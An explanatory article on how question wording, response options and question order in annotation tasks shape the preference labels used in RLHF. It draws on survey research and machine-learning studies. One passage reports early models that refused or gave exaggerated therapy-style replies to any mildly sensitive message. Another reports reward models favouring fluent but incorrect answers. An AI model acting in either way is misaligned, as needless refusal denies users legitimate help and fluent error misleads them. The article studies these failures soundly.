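# How question wording, response options and question order affect the human feedback used to train AI models

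## How an annotator's answer becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgments of their outputs. Chatbot developers use it because, after its first stage of training, a language model has only learned to continue text in the style of its training data, including the harmful and useless parts. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF turns many such judgments into a score that a computer can optimise.

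The people who make these judgments are called annotators, and most work for pay, often through companies that sell labelled data to AI developers. The annotation instrument is everything an annotator sees and answers: the instructions, the question, the response options, the layout and the order of the items. Survey researchers have known for decades that answers to a questionnaire shift when its wording, options or order change. If annotators' answers shift in the same way, a model learns from the instrument as well as from the material being judged. An instrument effect is a change in the labels caused by changing the instrument while the material stays the same.

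### From a click to a changed model

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get a deposit back from a landlord, and the developer has the model write two responses. Response A lists the legal steps in order. Response B is shorter and warmer, and suggests a phone call first. An annotator reads the prompt and both responses and answers a question such as "Which response is more helpful?"

Response options vary between projects. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, Lambert describes a five-point scale that runs from a strong preference for A, through a tie, to a strong preference for B. He also describes an eight-point scale with no tie, which Anthropic used in its early work on the Claude models. Anthropic's researchers reduced the eight grades to a binary signal before training. An annotator who barely preferred A therefore left the same record as one who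 found B worthless, consisting of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes the standard process in four steps. First, annotators rank outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several people judged the same output, the developer combines their answers, for example by majority rule. Third, a second AI model, the reward model, learns from the combined judgments to score any output. Fourth, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the language model on the comparisons themselves. These methods use the same kind of labels, so question wording, response options and question order can affect them too.

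In the final step, which involves no annotators, the language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training program uses the scores to adjust the language model. The click about the landlord thus affects answers to questions that no annotator has seen. Correcting a poor questionnaire afterwards is also expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with delivery typically taking six weeks, and the buyer and supplier agree on the instructions before collection begins.

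### A formula with no term for the question

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge picks one item over the other:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the probability that an annotator chooses A is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73 percent. Equal scores give 50 percent. Scores of 12 and 11 also give about 73 percent, because adding the same constant to every score leaves the probability unchanged, as Lambert points out.

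Training uses the formula to infer scores from annotators' clicks. The training program adjusts the reward model to make the recorded clicks as probable as possible. Each comparison carries a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Over many judgments of this one pair, the total penalty is lowest when the score difference equals ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of annotators who chose A. A share of 73 percent gives a difference of about 1. Real projects collect only a few judgments per pair and the network generalises across similar pairs, but training still pushes the scores in the same direction.

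Changing only the question can change the training signal. In an invented example, 73 percent of annotators choose A when asked which response is more helpful, but only 60 percent do when asked which they would rather receive. A reward model would learn a gap of about 1.0 between the two responses from the first question and about 0.4 from the second. If half the annotators saw each version and the developer pooled the answers, the gap would be about 0.7, which matches neither question.

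*Lecture 8*, a companion lecture to the RLHF Book, defines the reward model's score as r(x, y), a function of the prompt x and the response y. The function has no input for the wording of the question, the number of options or the side of the screen on which a response appeared, so any consistent effect these have on annotators' choices ends up in the scores as if it were a property of the text. The lecture also lists dependence on context and framing among the known features of human preferences. A developer can train one reward model on judgments of helpfulness and another on judgments of harm, but this does not separate the effects of different wordings of the same question.

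The damage depends on the pattern of the shift. If an instrument only makes annotators careless, their choices become more random and the learned differences in reward shrink towards zero. If it makes them favour some feature of the text, such as a confident opening sentence, the reward model learns to reward that feature. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Position*. An annotator who prefers A in three contexts out of four has a weak preference, and a developer can defend training on it, but the model should not learn variation that follows surface wording or the order of presentation.

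### How a person arrives at an answer

Dividing the act of answering into steps helps show where question design can affect an answer. The best-known division comes from *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000) by Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski. Effortmark's *Book review* lists the book's four components as comprehension, retrieval, judgment and response. *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement* (1988), by Tourangeau and Rasinski, had already used the same stages to explain why earlier questions change the answers to later ones. All of this work concerns surveys, so applying it to someone comparing two chatbot answers is an extrapolation, although most of the steps carry over easily.

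Comprehension means working out what the question asks and linking its key terms to concepts. The annotator with the landlord problem has to decide what "helpful" means. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that it may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Response A is probably more helpful in the first sense and response B in the second. Two annotators can therefore choose different responses even if they agree about every quality of both texts.

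Retrieval means bringing to mind whatever is relevant to the question. Tourangeau and Rasinski compare it to drawing a biased sample, because the ideas that come to mind most easily are over-represented. An annotator depends less on memory than a survey respondent does, because both responses are on the screen. But she still needs to recall the guidelines on legal advice, what she knows about tenancy law, and what was in the middle of response A when she reaches the end of response B. If the previous item concerned a fraudulent landlord, caution may come to mind sooner.

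In the judgment step, the annotator weighs the considerations she has retrieved. If she finds response A more complete and response B kinder, she has to decide how much each quality matters before she can choose between them. Tourangeau and Rasinski argue that in a hurried interview, whichever quality is salient gets more weight than it deserves. A questionnaire can make a quality salient simply by naming it.

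The annotator then has to fit her verdict to the options, which don't include "slightly better, but colder". If there is no option for a tie, she must choose one response, and a near-tie enters the data as a win. People also edit their answers at this stage to be consistent with what they said before or to make a good impression. An annotator may change her answer to match what she thinks the employer wants.

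The steps need not run in order. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, note that reading the response options may lead a respondent to reinterpret the question or remember something new before choosing an answer.

Because all four steps take effort, people may satisfice, which means giving an answer that is good enough instead of weighing all the options. Jon Krosnick brought the idea into survey research in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures* (1991) and distinguished two degrees of it. Respondents may retrieve and combine information in an incomplete or biased way, or they may skip both steps. Tourangeau (2018), in *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, accepts satisficing as a useful supplement to the four-step account, which largely leaves out motivation. Eckman and colleagues cite survey findings that respondents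 leave options unread in eye-tracking studies, tend not to read instructions, and take more shortcuts as questionnaires get longer. An annotator who satisfices might read the first lines of each response and choose the one that looks more thorough.

Even a conscientious annotator may have no settled preference to report. A constructed preference is one that a person forms when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind. Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people answer political survey questions in roughly this way. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no view but replies anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. However, Ghafouri and colleagues think that many comparisons do rest on stable preferences, especially those where one response is clearly better. They expect more trouble with political neutrality, harmfulness, emotional support and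 other matters that involve values.

### Separating the instrument from everything else

A developer who compares two existing datasets, one with the word "helpful" in the question and one with "better", learns little about how the wording affected the labels. Different people labelled the two sets, and they probably worked in different months, for different pay, and judged different responses. Any of these factors could explain a difference in the labels.

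A split-ballot experiment rules out other explanations for a difference in answers. The researcher writes two or more versions of a question, randomly assigns each participant to one of them, and compares the answers. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics, diligence and every other trait, including traits nobody thought to measure. If both groups also judge the same material, a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the difference between the versions. Asking the same people both versions would require fewer participants, but they would remember their first answer, and it would influence their second.

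Opinion research on the Monetary Control Bill shows how much such a comparison can reveal. The bill was an obscure measure before the US Congress, and most respondents had no opinion of it. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser had noticed that people who worried about inflation tended to support the bill, and suspected that they took it for an anti-inflation measure. Tourangeau and Rasinski tested this suspicion with three versions of a questionnaire that differed only in the questions asked before the one about the bill.

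| Earlier questions | Favour | Oppose | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation questions in a block just before | 27.5% | 17.5% | 55.0% |
| The same inflation questions, scattered | 8.8% | 20.0% | 71.2% |
| Neutral questions | 12.5% | 25.0% | 62.5% |

Support was more than twice as high after the block of inflation questions as after neutral ones, and fewer people said that they did not know. Support did not rise in this way when the same questions were scattered through the questionnaire. Tourangeau and Rasinski then repeated the experiment with another unfamiliar issue and found that the effect disappeared once the wording made clear what the issue was. This suggests that the effect arose at the comprehension step, with people inferring what the question meant from the neighbouring questions because its own wording was unclear.

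The same design suits annotation tasks because the researcher can give every group identical items. Eckman and colleagues describe a 2023 text classification study by Christoph Kern and colleagues. Annotators decided whether tweets contained hate speech or offensive language, and were randomly assigned to answer both questions on one screen or on two. The two-screen version produced more labels of both kinds, and models trained on its labels performed better on several measures.

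A split-ballot experiment can show that two versions of an annotation task produce different labels, but not which labels are better for training. To judge that, a developer needs a standard outside the experiment, and for a question like "Which response do you prefer?" there may not be one.

### RLHF as a form of survey research

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF is itself partly survey research, because it elicits, filters and aggregates human judgments, and partly content moderation, because the result determines which outputs a model may produce. They concentrate on how a developer's values enter through the choice of raters and the instructions raters receive. They say that in practice developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour and then filter out or collapse the disagreements that remain, although RLHF has a reputation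 for learning what people want.

In their view, current RLHF pipelines fall short in four ways when judged as surveys. The first is construct validity, or whether an item measures the quality it names, so that a judgment of "harmlessness" is about harm and not about tone. The second is the definition of the population, since RLHF developers seldom say whose opinion a sample represents, as pollsters must. The third is aggregation, or how separate answers are combined into one, and the fourth is interpretation, or what anyone may conclude from the result.

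The argument is based on a critical reading of OpenAI's public technical reports, system cards and product documentation from 2017 onwards, so it is evidence about what one company has disclosed. A developer could pretest its questions carefully without saying so publicly, so the documents support the complaint about transparency more firmly than the complaint about quality. But secrecy is common across the field. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. He adds that the effects of subtle interface changes on the people who use the interfaces are not well studied.

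### Where the comparison with surveys is weak

Pollsters want to know what share of a population holds a view, while AI developers want a model that will judge new cases well, so they need different data. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) contrasts surveys, which sample rare groups in proportion to their numbers, with machine-learning datasets, which deliberately over-represent rare cases so that the model can learn them. A shift of three percentage points in the answers could spoil an election poll but might change very little in a training set if it affects all items equally.

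Annotators also do a different kind of work from survey respondents, who mostly answer a limited set of varied questions about themselves. Annotators answer the same question about one item after another, often until they choose to quit. This repetition could make them more consistent, as they settle on what "helpful" means, or less careful, as they get bored. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter lean towards the second possibility and suggest that repetition may make annotators more prone to the familiar survey problems.

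Annotators also follow written instructions, which in commercial projects are intricate and cover many corner cases and priorities. Good instructions should reduce the effect of a vague question by defining its terms, but only if annotators read and absorb them. Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter report that annotators commonly receive a PDF of instructions and start production work immediately, without feedback. They consider it better practice to require annotators to pass a test on items with known answers first, and to revise the instructions as annotators report ambiguities.

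How far the comparison with surveys holds depends on what the developer wants from annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They may supply evidence, either about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, as representatives of the public, to decide how a system should behave. An annotator in the first role resembles a trained clerk more than a survey respondent, and the designers can overrule her mistakes. The comparison fits best where annotators stand for a community or a public. The wording of a question can shift the task from one role to another. For example, "Which best fits company policy?" calls for the designers' view, while "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" calls for other people's.

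The usual quality checks can miss the effects of question wording, response options and question order. Test items with known answers cover only cases the designers have already settled, which are rarely the close calls where wording is most likely to change an answer. Agreement between annotators doesn't rule out these effects either, because a question can push all of them toward the same answer.

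## How the wording of the question changes the label

In 1941 Donald Rugg published the best-known demonstration that changing one word can change a survey result. He asked a random half of his American sample, "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" He asked the other half the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Not allowing the speeches means forbidding them, so the two groups should have been equally restrictive, but 75 percent of the first group would not allow the speeches and only 54 percent of the second would forbid them. Frankovic compares Rugg's result with several later ones in *Forbid Or Allow?*, a column she wrote as director of surveys at CBS News.

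| Topic | Would "not allow" | Would "forbid" |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy, US, 1941 | 75% | 54% |
| Marriage between black and white people, US, 1989 | 32% | 19% |
| Speech by an admitted communist, US, 1989 | 35% | 34% |

In New Zealand in 1989, 13 percent of respondents agreed that the law should allow public speeches that promote racism, but 31 percent disagreed that it should forbid them. Schuman and Presser repeated the American experiment in the 1970s and included it in their book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). Bregje Holleman later analysed all the forbid/allow research since 1940 in *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (1999). She found that people answer "no" to a "forbid" question more often than "yes" to the matching "allow" question. The average difference was large, but it varied widely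 between experiments. Some of the variation was related to the complexity of the issue, which Holleman took as a sign that the strength of people's attitudes matters.

Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to Macmillan's textbook exercise *It Depends How You Ask*. If so, the verb acts at the retrieval step, by bringing free speech to mind. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, asked whether the difference might arise later, when people fit an attitude to one of the response options. Her article *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'. An explanation for the forbid/allow asymmetry* reports experiments that support this later explanation. People in both groups held similar attitudes but translated them differently into answers. Someone with mild reservations about a speech, unlike someone with a firm view, may find "yes,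 forbid it" too harsh and "yes, allow it" too approving, and so answer "no" to both questions.

These are all opinion surveys, but the same effect could occur in content moderation. An annotator who finds a comment unpleasant but tolerable might answer "no" to both "Should the forum remove this comment?" and "Should the forum keep this comment?" Whether the developer would notice depends on how they combine the answers. Both of Rugg's questions produced a majority for restriction, so a majority rule would have given the same label for both. If 60 percent had chosen restriction under one wording and 45 percent under the other, the label would have reversed, even though that gap is smaller than Rugg's.

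### Agreeing with a statement or rating a quality

A questionnaire can ask whether people agree with a statement such as "This text is clear", or it can ask them to rate the text on a scale from "unclear" to "clear". The usual worry about agree/disagree statements is acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Acquiescence is an easy form of satisficing, since agreeing takes less effort than looking for reasons to object.

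*Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) reviews mixed evidence from earlier studies. A 1967 study found that for most items people were more likely to agree with a positive statement, such as that advertising leads to better products, than to disagree with its negative counterpart. A 1974 study found the same for seven of twelve statements. Other researchers found no difference between statements and scales that name both ends.

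Kamoen and colleagues then ran twelve split-ballot experiments of their own, with 1,619 people. The task was unusually close to annotation, because participants read a text and then rated its quality. The texts included a magazine for people with epilepsy, an appeal for organ donors and an advertisement for a credit card. One group responded to positive statements ("The text is personal") and another to negative statements ("The text is impersonal"). In eleven of the experiments, a third group used scales that named both ends. The table gives the average ratings for five of the thirteen word pairs, on a roughly seven-point scale where higher numbers mean a better opinion of the text.

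| Quality | Negative statement | Positive statement | Scale naming both ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inviting | 4.28 | 3.49 | 3.84 |
| Personal | 3.90 | 3.31 | 3.55 |
| Simple | 5.26 | 4.59 | 4.60 |
| Clear | 5.21 | 4.94 | 4.75 |
| Interesting | 4.12 | 3.93 | 3.56 |

Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content, should have made the positive statements produce the best ratings and the negative statements the worst. Instead, the negative statement produced a better average rating than the positive one in all thirteen pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in five. People were more willing to deny that a text was impersonal than to say that it was personal. This resembles the forbid/allow result, where people were also reluctant to endorse either description.

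For ten of the thirteen pairs, average ratings did not differ significantly between positive statements and scales that named both ends. Choosing between asking whether raters agree that "This response is clear" and using a scale from unclear to clear is therefore less risky than mixing positive and negative statements. Kamoen and colleagues advise against such mixing because it adds error when several items measure one quality. They also warn against treating disagreement with a statement as agreement with its opposite, since someone who disagrees that a book is fascinating has not called it boring.

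The size of the effect is hard to predict for any one study. For "personal" the average difference was 0.59 points, but Kamoen and colleagues calculate that the difference would fall between −0.45 and 1.63 in 80 percent of future studies. The twelve experiments differed in their readers, their texts and the position of the questions, so the same pair of wordings could have a large effect in one project and none in another.

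### When wording matters little

Frankovic considers double-digit differences the exception. CBS News found that it made no difference whether a poll called a candidate "Hillary Clinton" or "Hillary Rodham Clinton". The network also asked whether the Iraq war had been worth its costs, describing the outcome to half the sample as "the result of the war" and to the other half as "removing Saddam Hussein from power". The second description drew more support early in the war, but in later polls the difference was small or absent. One plausible reason is that people had made up their minds by then and no longer relied on the wording to decide what to weigh.

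The same reasoning explains why survey researchers expect opinion questions to be more sensitive to wording than factual ones. Whether someone owns a car doesn't depend on the question, so any clear wording should lead her to the same answer. Factual questions still go wrong when a term is ambiguous or memory fails. With an opinion question, the respondent must also decide which considerations count and how strong a feeling deserves a "yes", and the wording can influence both decisions.

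Many annotation questions that look factual are partly matters of judgment. The wording of the question hardly affects whether an annotator says a photograph contains a dog. But to say whether the dog is large, she has to decide what counts as large, and she may decide differently if the dog could lose its home because of her answer.

### Asking for a fact or for a verdict

In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of difference on four datasets of 2,000 items each. They invented a simple rule for each dataset and recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. One group saw no rule and only marked whether each of three features was present. The researchers counted the item as a violation if an annotator marked any of them. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then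 marked which features justified the verdict. Twenty people in each group labelled each item.

| Dataset | Features that break the rule | Average gap in violation labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (photographs) | High skin exposure; text or graphics; short shorts or skirt | About 10 points |
| Meal (photographs) | High sugar; much fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | About 20 points |
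| Pet (photographs of dogs) | Large; not well groomed; aggressive in appearance | About 20 points |
| Comment (online posts) | Negative remarks about race, gender and similar traits; threats; obscene language | About 10 points |

The gap is the average absolute difference between the two conditions in the share of annotators who found a violation. The feature questions usually produced more violations than the direct question about the rule. In the Meal dataset, 37.8 percent of the photographs received significantly different labels under the two conditions, compared with 3.5 percent of the posts in the Comment dataset. Among the meals that annotators disagreed about most, the figure was 63 percent.

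Part of the gap could come from errors adding up across features. Suppose a rule has three features, and any one of them counts as a violation. If an annotator wrongly ticks each absent feature 5 percent of the time, and her mistakes are independent, about 14 percent of items with none of the features will be labeled violations. But for 11 of the 12 features, people were also less likely to report the feature when they were judging a violation. For example, people asked whether a dog broke the building's rules were less likely to call it large.

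Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether missing context explained the result, since people may judge skin exposure differently in an office than at a party. They added a condition in which annotators knew the setting when they judged the features, for example whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". These annotators' labels still differed significantly from the verdicts in all four datasets. For meals and pets, the added context did not significantly change the feature labels. In a further check, it did not matter whether annotators gave the verdict before or after they judged the features.

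Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that annotators gave the benefit of the doubt when they passed judgment. A wrong verdict may harm someone in a way that a wrong description does not. If so, the annotators saw the same dog but wanted more evidence before acting on what they saw. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment did not measure how serious annotators thought a mistake would be.

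The difference carried over into trained models. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them on new items that people had labelled with direct verdicts. Models trained on the feature labels were less accurate and found violations where the human judges had found none. Accuracy fell by about as much as if the researchers had randomly corrupted 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarded 50 to 95 percent of the data. On the Comment dataset, replacing a small language model trained on feature labels with a larger one trained on the same labels raised accuracy by 2.1 percent. Training the small model on verdict labels instead raised it by 5.5 percent, although results on this dataset varied considerably between training runs.

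This is some of the clearest evidence that the question put to annotators can alter a model's behaviour, but it comes from classification and has three weaknesses. The researchers released the conditions in successive batches of jobs and barred people from joining more than one condition per dataset, which is weaker than random assignment. They also picked items in which at least one forbidden feature was arguably present, so ordinary material, with fewer borderline cases, would probably show smaller gaps. Finally, the test used verdict labels, which favoured models trained on verdicts. It therefore measures how much worse a model performs when it is trained on one question and deployed to answer another, but cannot show that verdicts are the better labels for every purpose.

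### Changing only the comparison question

The most direct experiment on pairwise comparisons is in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025). It used routes in a simple video game rather than chatbot answers. Subjects first learned the game, in which a delivery vehicle loses points for moving, gains points for collecting coins and wins a large reward for reaching its destination. They then saw pairs of short paths, usually three moves long, and chose one path from each pair.

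People can make such a choice by at least two standards. Suppose that each move loses one point and each coin earns one. One path picks up a coin but heads away from the destination, for a total of −2. The other collects nothing and heads straight for the destination, for a total of −3. The detour has the better score so far, which the researchers call partial return. The direct path is the better decision because it gives up none of the reward still available, and the researchers call the loss from poor decisions regret. A reward-learning program has to assume one of these standards, and it will misinterpret people's choices if they used the other.

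The researchers randomly assigned subjects to one of three questions and kept the rest of the interface the same. Nine people remained in each group, and each judged 50 pairs. The table shows how often the choices matched the standard the question was meant to encourage, next to the rate for the neutral question.

| Question | Standard | Match with neutral question | Match with this question |
|---|---|---|---|
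| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" Only the "immediate outcomes" wording produced a statistically significant shift (p below 0.05), and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe the effect as relatively small. The "decision-making" wording may have failed because people already tended to use that standard when they answered the neutral question, so there was less scope to change their answers.

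The researchers next learned reward functions from random portions of each dataset and checked how well a simulated driver performed with them. Rewards learned from answers to either steering question led to near-optimal driving more often than those from the neutral question, provided that the learning program assumed the matching standard. The researchers judged this by comparing curves and did not run a significance test. The improvement for the "decision-making" question is also puzzling, because that question barely changed how well people's choices fitted the standard.

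A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so the best decision could lead to a bad outcome. The researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider both the points a path earned and how promising its end position was. The wording did not significantly shift choices towards that standard, but it did significantly shift them towards regret, which the researchers had intended a different question to encourage. The "decision-making" question again produced no significant shift, and its effect on the learned rewards was mixed.

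Nine people per group is a small sample for drawing any conclusion. The researchers discarded 33 of the 60 people they recruited for the main experiment, mostly for failing a comprehension test given after the comparisons. They also dropped anyone who had chosen the worst possible ending over a better one, so who stayed in the sample depended partly on the answers being studied. The statistical test compared answers pair by pair, although each person had supplied about 50 answers. One subject with an unusual strategy could therefore have influenced the result more than the p-value reflects.

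Wording also influenced annotators less than training did. In a separate experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to calculate the score so far, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked which path had the highest score. Their choices matched the partial-return standard 75.5 percent of the time, compared with 53.7 percent for an untrained group. A developer who needs annotators to apply a particular standard probably can't rely on one well-chosen phrase. The researchers chose their phrases by voting among themselves, without first testing them on annotators.

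For chatbots, this finding is at most suggestive. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most language model training treats a response as a single step, where the different standards largely coincide. They expect the distinction to matter more for models that carry out long tasks. An annotator asked "Which is better?" about such work could judge either the result so far or the decisions behind it.

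### When the criterion is a single vague word

The comparison questions used to train chatbots often rely on a broad adjective such as "helpful". *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected its early preference data. Annotators chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn, and chose "the more helpful and honest response". The researchers largely let the annotators decide what helpfulness and harmfulness meant, hoping that a diverse crowd would produce good data without intensive checking.

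However, the crowd was small, and at one stage roughly 20 people had produced about 80 percent of the data. When a few people supply most of the labels, their personal readings of a vague word can greatly influence the data. Anthropic's researchers later compared their own choices with those of the annotators and found average agreement of only about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent by chance. Differences in care or skill may account for part of the disagreement. Nobody tested a more precise question for comparison, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the word "helpful".

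The question also asked about helpfulness and honesty together, though the two can conflict. Survey designers call this a double-barrelled question. Someone who finds one response more helpful and the other more honest cannot report both judgments. In a test example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how US presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing, and the other gives a fluent explanation with errors. The reward model strongly preferred the fluent one. Bai and colleagues suspect that this happened because a person had written the example, while all the training responses came from language models. But annotators who choose apparent helpfulness over honesty would also push a model towards preferring fluent, incorrect responses, and Bai and colleagues report that their annotators often preferred responses with web links that did not work.

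Written instructions narrowed the meaning of "helpful" somewhat. They told annotators that lying isn't helpful, that the assistant should help as a friend or an expert would, and that they should be suspicious of statistics and links. The preference for broken links suggests that annotators do not always apply the definition in the instructions when they choose a response.

### Asking for the worse response

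To collect its data on harm, Anthropic had annotators try to provoke the model into bad behaviour and then choose the more harmful of two responses, instead of the less harmful one. This reversal makes no difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the probability that A is more harmful than B is 70 percent, the probability that A is less harmful is 30 percent, so a developer can swap the labels.

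It is less certain that people treat the two questions as opposites. Ratings collected by Kamoen and colleagues suggest that they do not for some qualities. But Balagopalan and colleagues asked some annotators whether an item complied with a rule and others whether it violated the rule, and found no significant difference. Reversing a question therefore does not necessarily change the labels, and neither study tested this on a choice between two responses.

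In early trials, Bai and colleagues asked annotators to provoke harmful behaviour and then pick the least harmful response. Some annotators found this confusing, which often led to errors in the data. They had spent several minutes pursuing one goal and then had to reward its opposite, so they could easily have picked the wrong response by mistake. The researchers did not run a split-ballot test of "more harmful" against "less harmful".

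Asking for the more harmful response avoided that conflict but created the other problem. The conversation continued from whichever response the annotator chose, so each choice steered it further towards harm. The dataset therefore contained many examples of what a model should avoid and few of how it might respond well to a dangerous request. A model could score highly by refusing. Earlier in the project, many trained models gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed even slight displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to optimising too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and think their data collection contributed. They partly corrected it by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, and recommend that other developers let annotators choose the better response.

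The damage here occurred because the labeler's answer determined what she saw next, which doesn't usually happen in an ordinary survey. If both wordings had been used with finished conversations, the labels might have been much the same.

### Telling annotators what the labels are for

People may also change their answers when they believe a machine will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues summarise two studies by Treiman and colleagues, from 2024 and 2025, in which people often did this. Some overrode their own judgment to teach the system a norm they thought it should have. An annotator might enjoy a sarcastic reply but still choose the polite one because she thinks an AI model ought to be polite.

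A sentence about the purpose of the work is therefore part of the annotation instrument. Anthropic's instructions contained many such sentences, including a warning not to "reward" false claims and an explanation that choosing a middle option between two bad responses would avoid teaching the AI bad behaviour. Annotators who read them had good reason to answer as teachers rather than as ordinary users. Without a comparison group, nobody can say whether this changed the labels, or by how much.

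Some statements of purpose have little effect. Balagopalan and colleagues found that describing the setting made no significant difference to the feature labels for meals and pets. In the studies by Treiman and colleagues, people learned of a consequence of their own answers, which may have a stronger effect. Hiding the purpose would not necessarily give better data. The answers people give as teachers are the relevant ones if a developer wants to know how people think a model should behave, but they introduce an error if the aim is to predict which response a user will enjoy.

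### Distortion or a choice of what to measure

Researchers disagree about whether question wording should steer annotators. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues favor it. They think a person has an underlying sense of what is good, and the question only affects how she turns that sense into a choice. If a learning program is designed on the assumption that people judge by a particular standard, it makes sense to ask a question that encourages them to use it. They compare two judgments about a lottery: winning is better than losing, but buying a ticket is a poor decision. Both are true, and a model could learn from each as long as it does not treat one as the other.

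The researchers' own data also show the risk. They asked the annotators they had trained how often they agreed with the standard they were taught, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Those taught to choose by the score so far averaged 4.2, while those taught to choose by the best final score still within reach averaged 6.3. The first group followed its training quite faithfully despite having doubts about it. Their labels suited the learning program, but calling them the annotators' preferences would be misleading.

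Balagopalan and colleagues argue that the right wording depends on how the model will be used. If a system will decide whether people have broken a rule, they say, it should learn from human judgments of whether the rule was broken, and labels that only record features then contain measurement error. They leave open whether people judge better when they establish the facts first or when they reach a verdict and then justify it. A school that wants its dress code enforced literally might regard the annotators' leniency as the error. Paul Röttger and colleagues (2022) make a related distinction between tasks that invite annotators' own varied beliefs and tasks that ask them to apply one prescribed belief. Balagopalan and colleagues reply that both kinds of task ask whether something is present rather than asking for a verdict.

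Much of the disagreement depends on whether the developer can define what the label should measure without referring to the question. In the driving game, the researchers knew the true scores, so they could check whether a wording led to better rewards. A moderation team can at least specify that labels should follow a written policy. In both cases, a wording that brings annotators closer to the target is an improvement, even though it steers them. When a question asks only for a preference and there is no such target, Holleman's conclusion about "forbid" and "allow" applies. Both questions can be valid measures of the same attitude and still produce different percentages, so neither percentage is the true level of support.

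The choice of wording becomes hard to defend when the developer does not disclose it. If a company asks annotators which response shows better judgment and then announces that people prefer its model, it is reporting something it did not measure. Balagopalan and colleagues propose that anyone who releases a dataset or a model should publish the exact questions that annotators answered and state which uses the labels suit. Outsiders could then see what the annotators had judged, although this would not settle which wording was right.

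## How scale labels, midpoints and tie options change the label

Two projects can ask annotators the same question and collect different labels because one offers two answers and the other seven. Survey researchers have tested most features of response options, including the numbers on a scale, the range it covers, the midpoint and the "don't know" box. Nearly all the experiments are about people's opinions or habits. The few from machine learning involve text classification, summaries, images and robots rather than comparisons of chatbot answers.

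### Numbers can change what a label means

In July 1988 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked 1,032 adults how successful they had been in life. Interviewers showed them a ladder with eleven steps, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The steps ran from 0 to 10 for a random group and from −5 to +5 for everyone else. *Rating Scales Numeric Values May Change the Meaning of Scale Labels* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports that 34 percent of people chose one of the six lowest steps on the 0-to-10 ladder, compared with 13 percent on the ladder that began at −5. With both ladders converted to a 0-to-10 scale, the average rating was 6.4 on the first and 7.3 on the second.

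Schwarz and his co-authors think people used the numbers to interpret the label, reading "not at all successful" as a lack of success when it was next to a 0 and as outright failure when it was next to a −5. Someone who has had neither major successes nor major failures would therefore belong near the bottom of the scale that starts at 0, but well above the bottom of the one that starts at −5.

People may also shift their ratings because they dislike giving themselves a negative score. To test this, the researchers asked 101 students to rate either their own lives or their parents' lives, and the numbering shifted both kinds of rating. They then showed 22 students a stranger's rating of his satisfaction with his health and asked them to guess how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. Students who read that he had chosen −4 guessed 2.2 visits on average, while those who read that he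 had chosen 1, the same step on the 0-to-10 version, guessed 1.0. The sample was very small, but the students were interpreting a stranger's rating, so they had no negative score of their own to avoid.

*The Effects of Numerical Labels on Response Scales* examined number labels in mail and other self-administered surveys. Across 31 experiments, people generally avoided zero and negative numbers more than the matching positive numbers.

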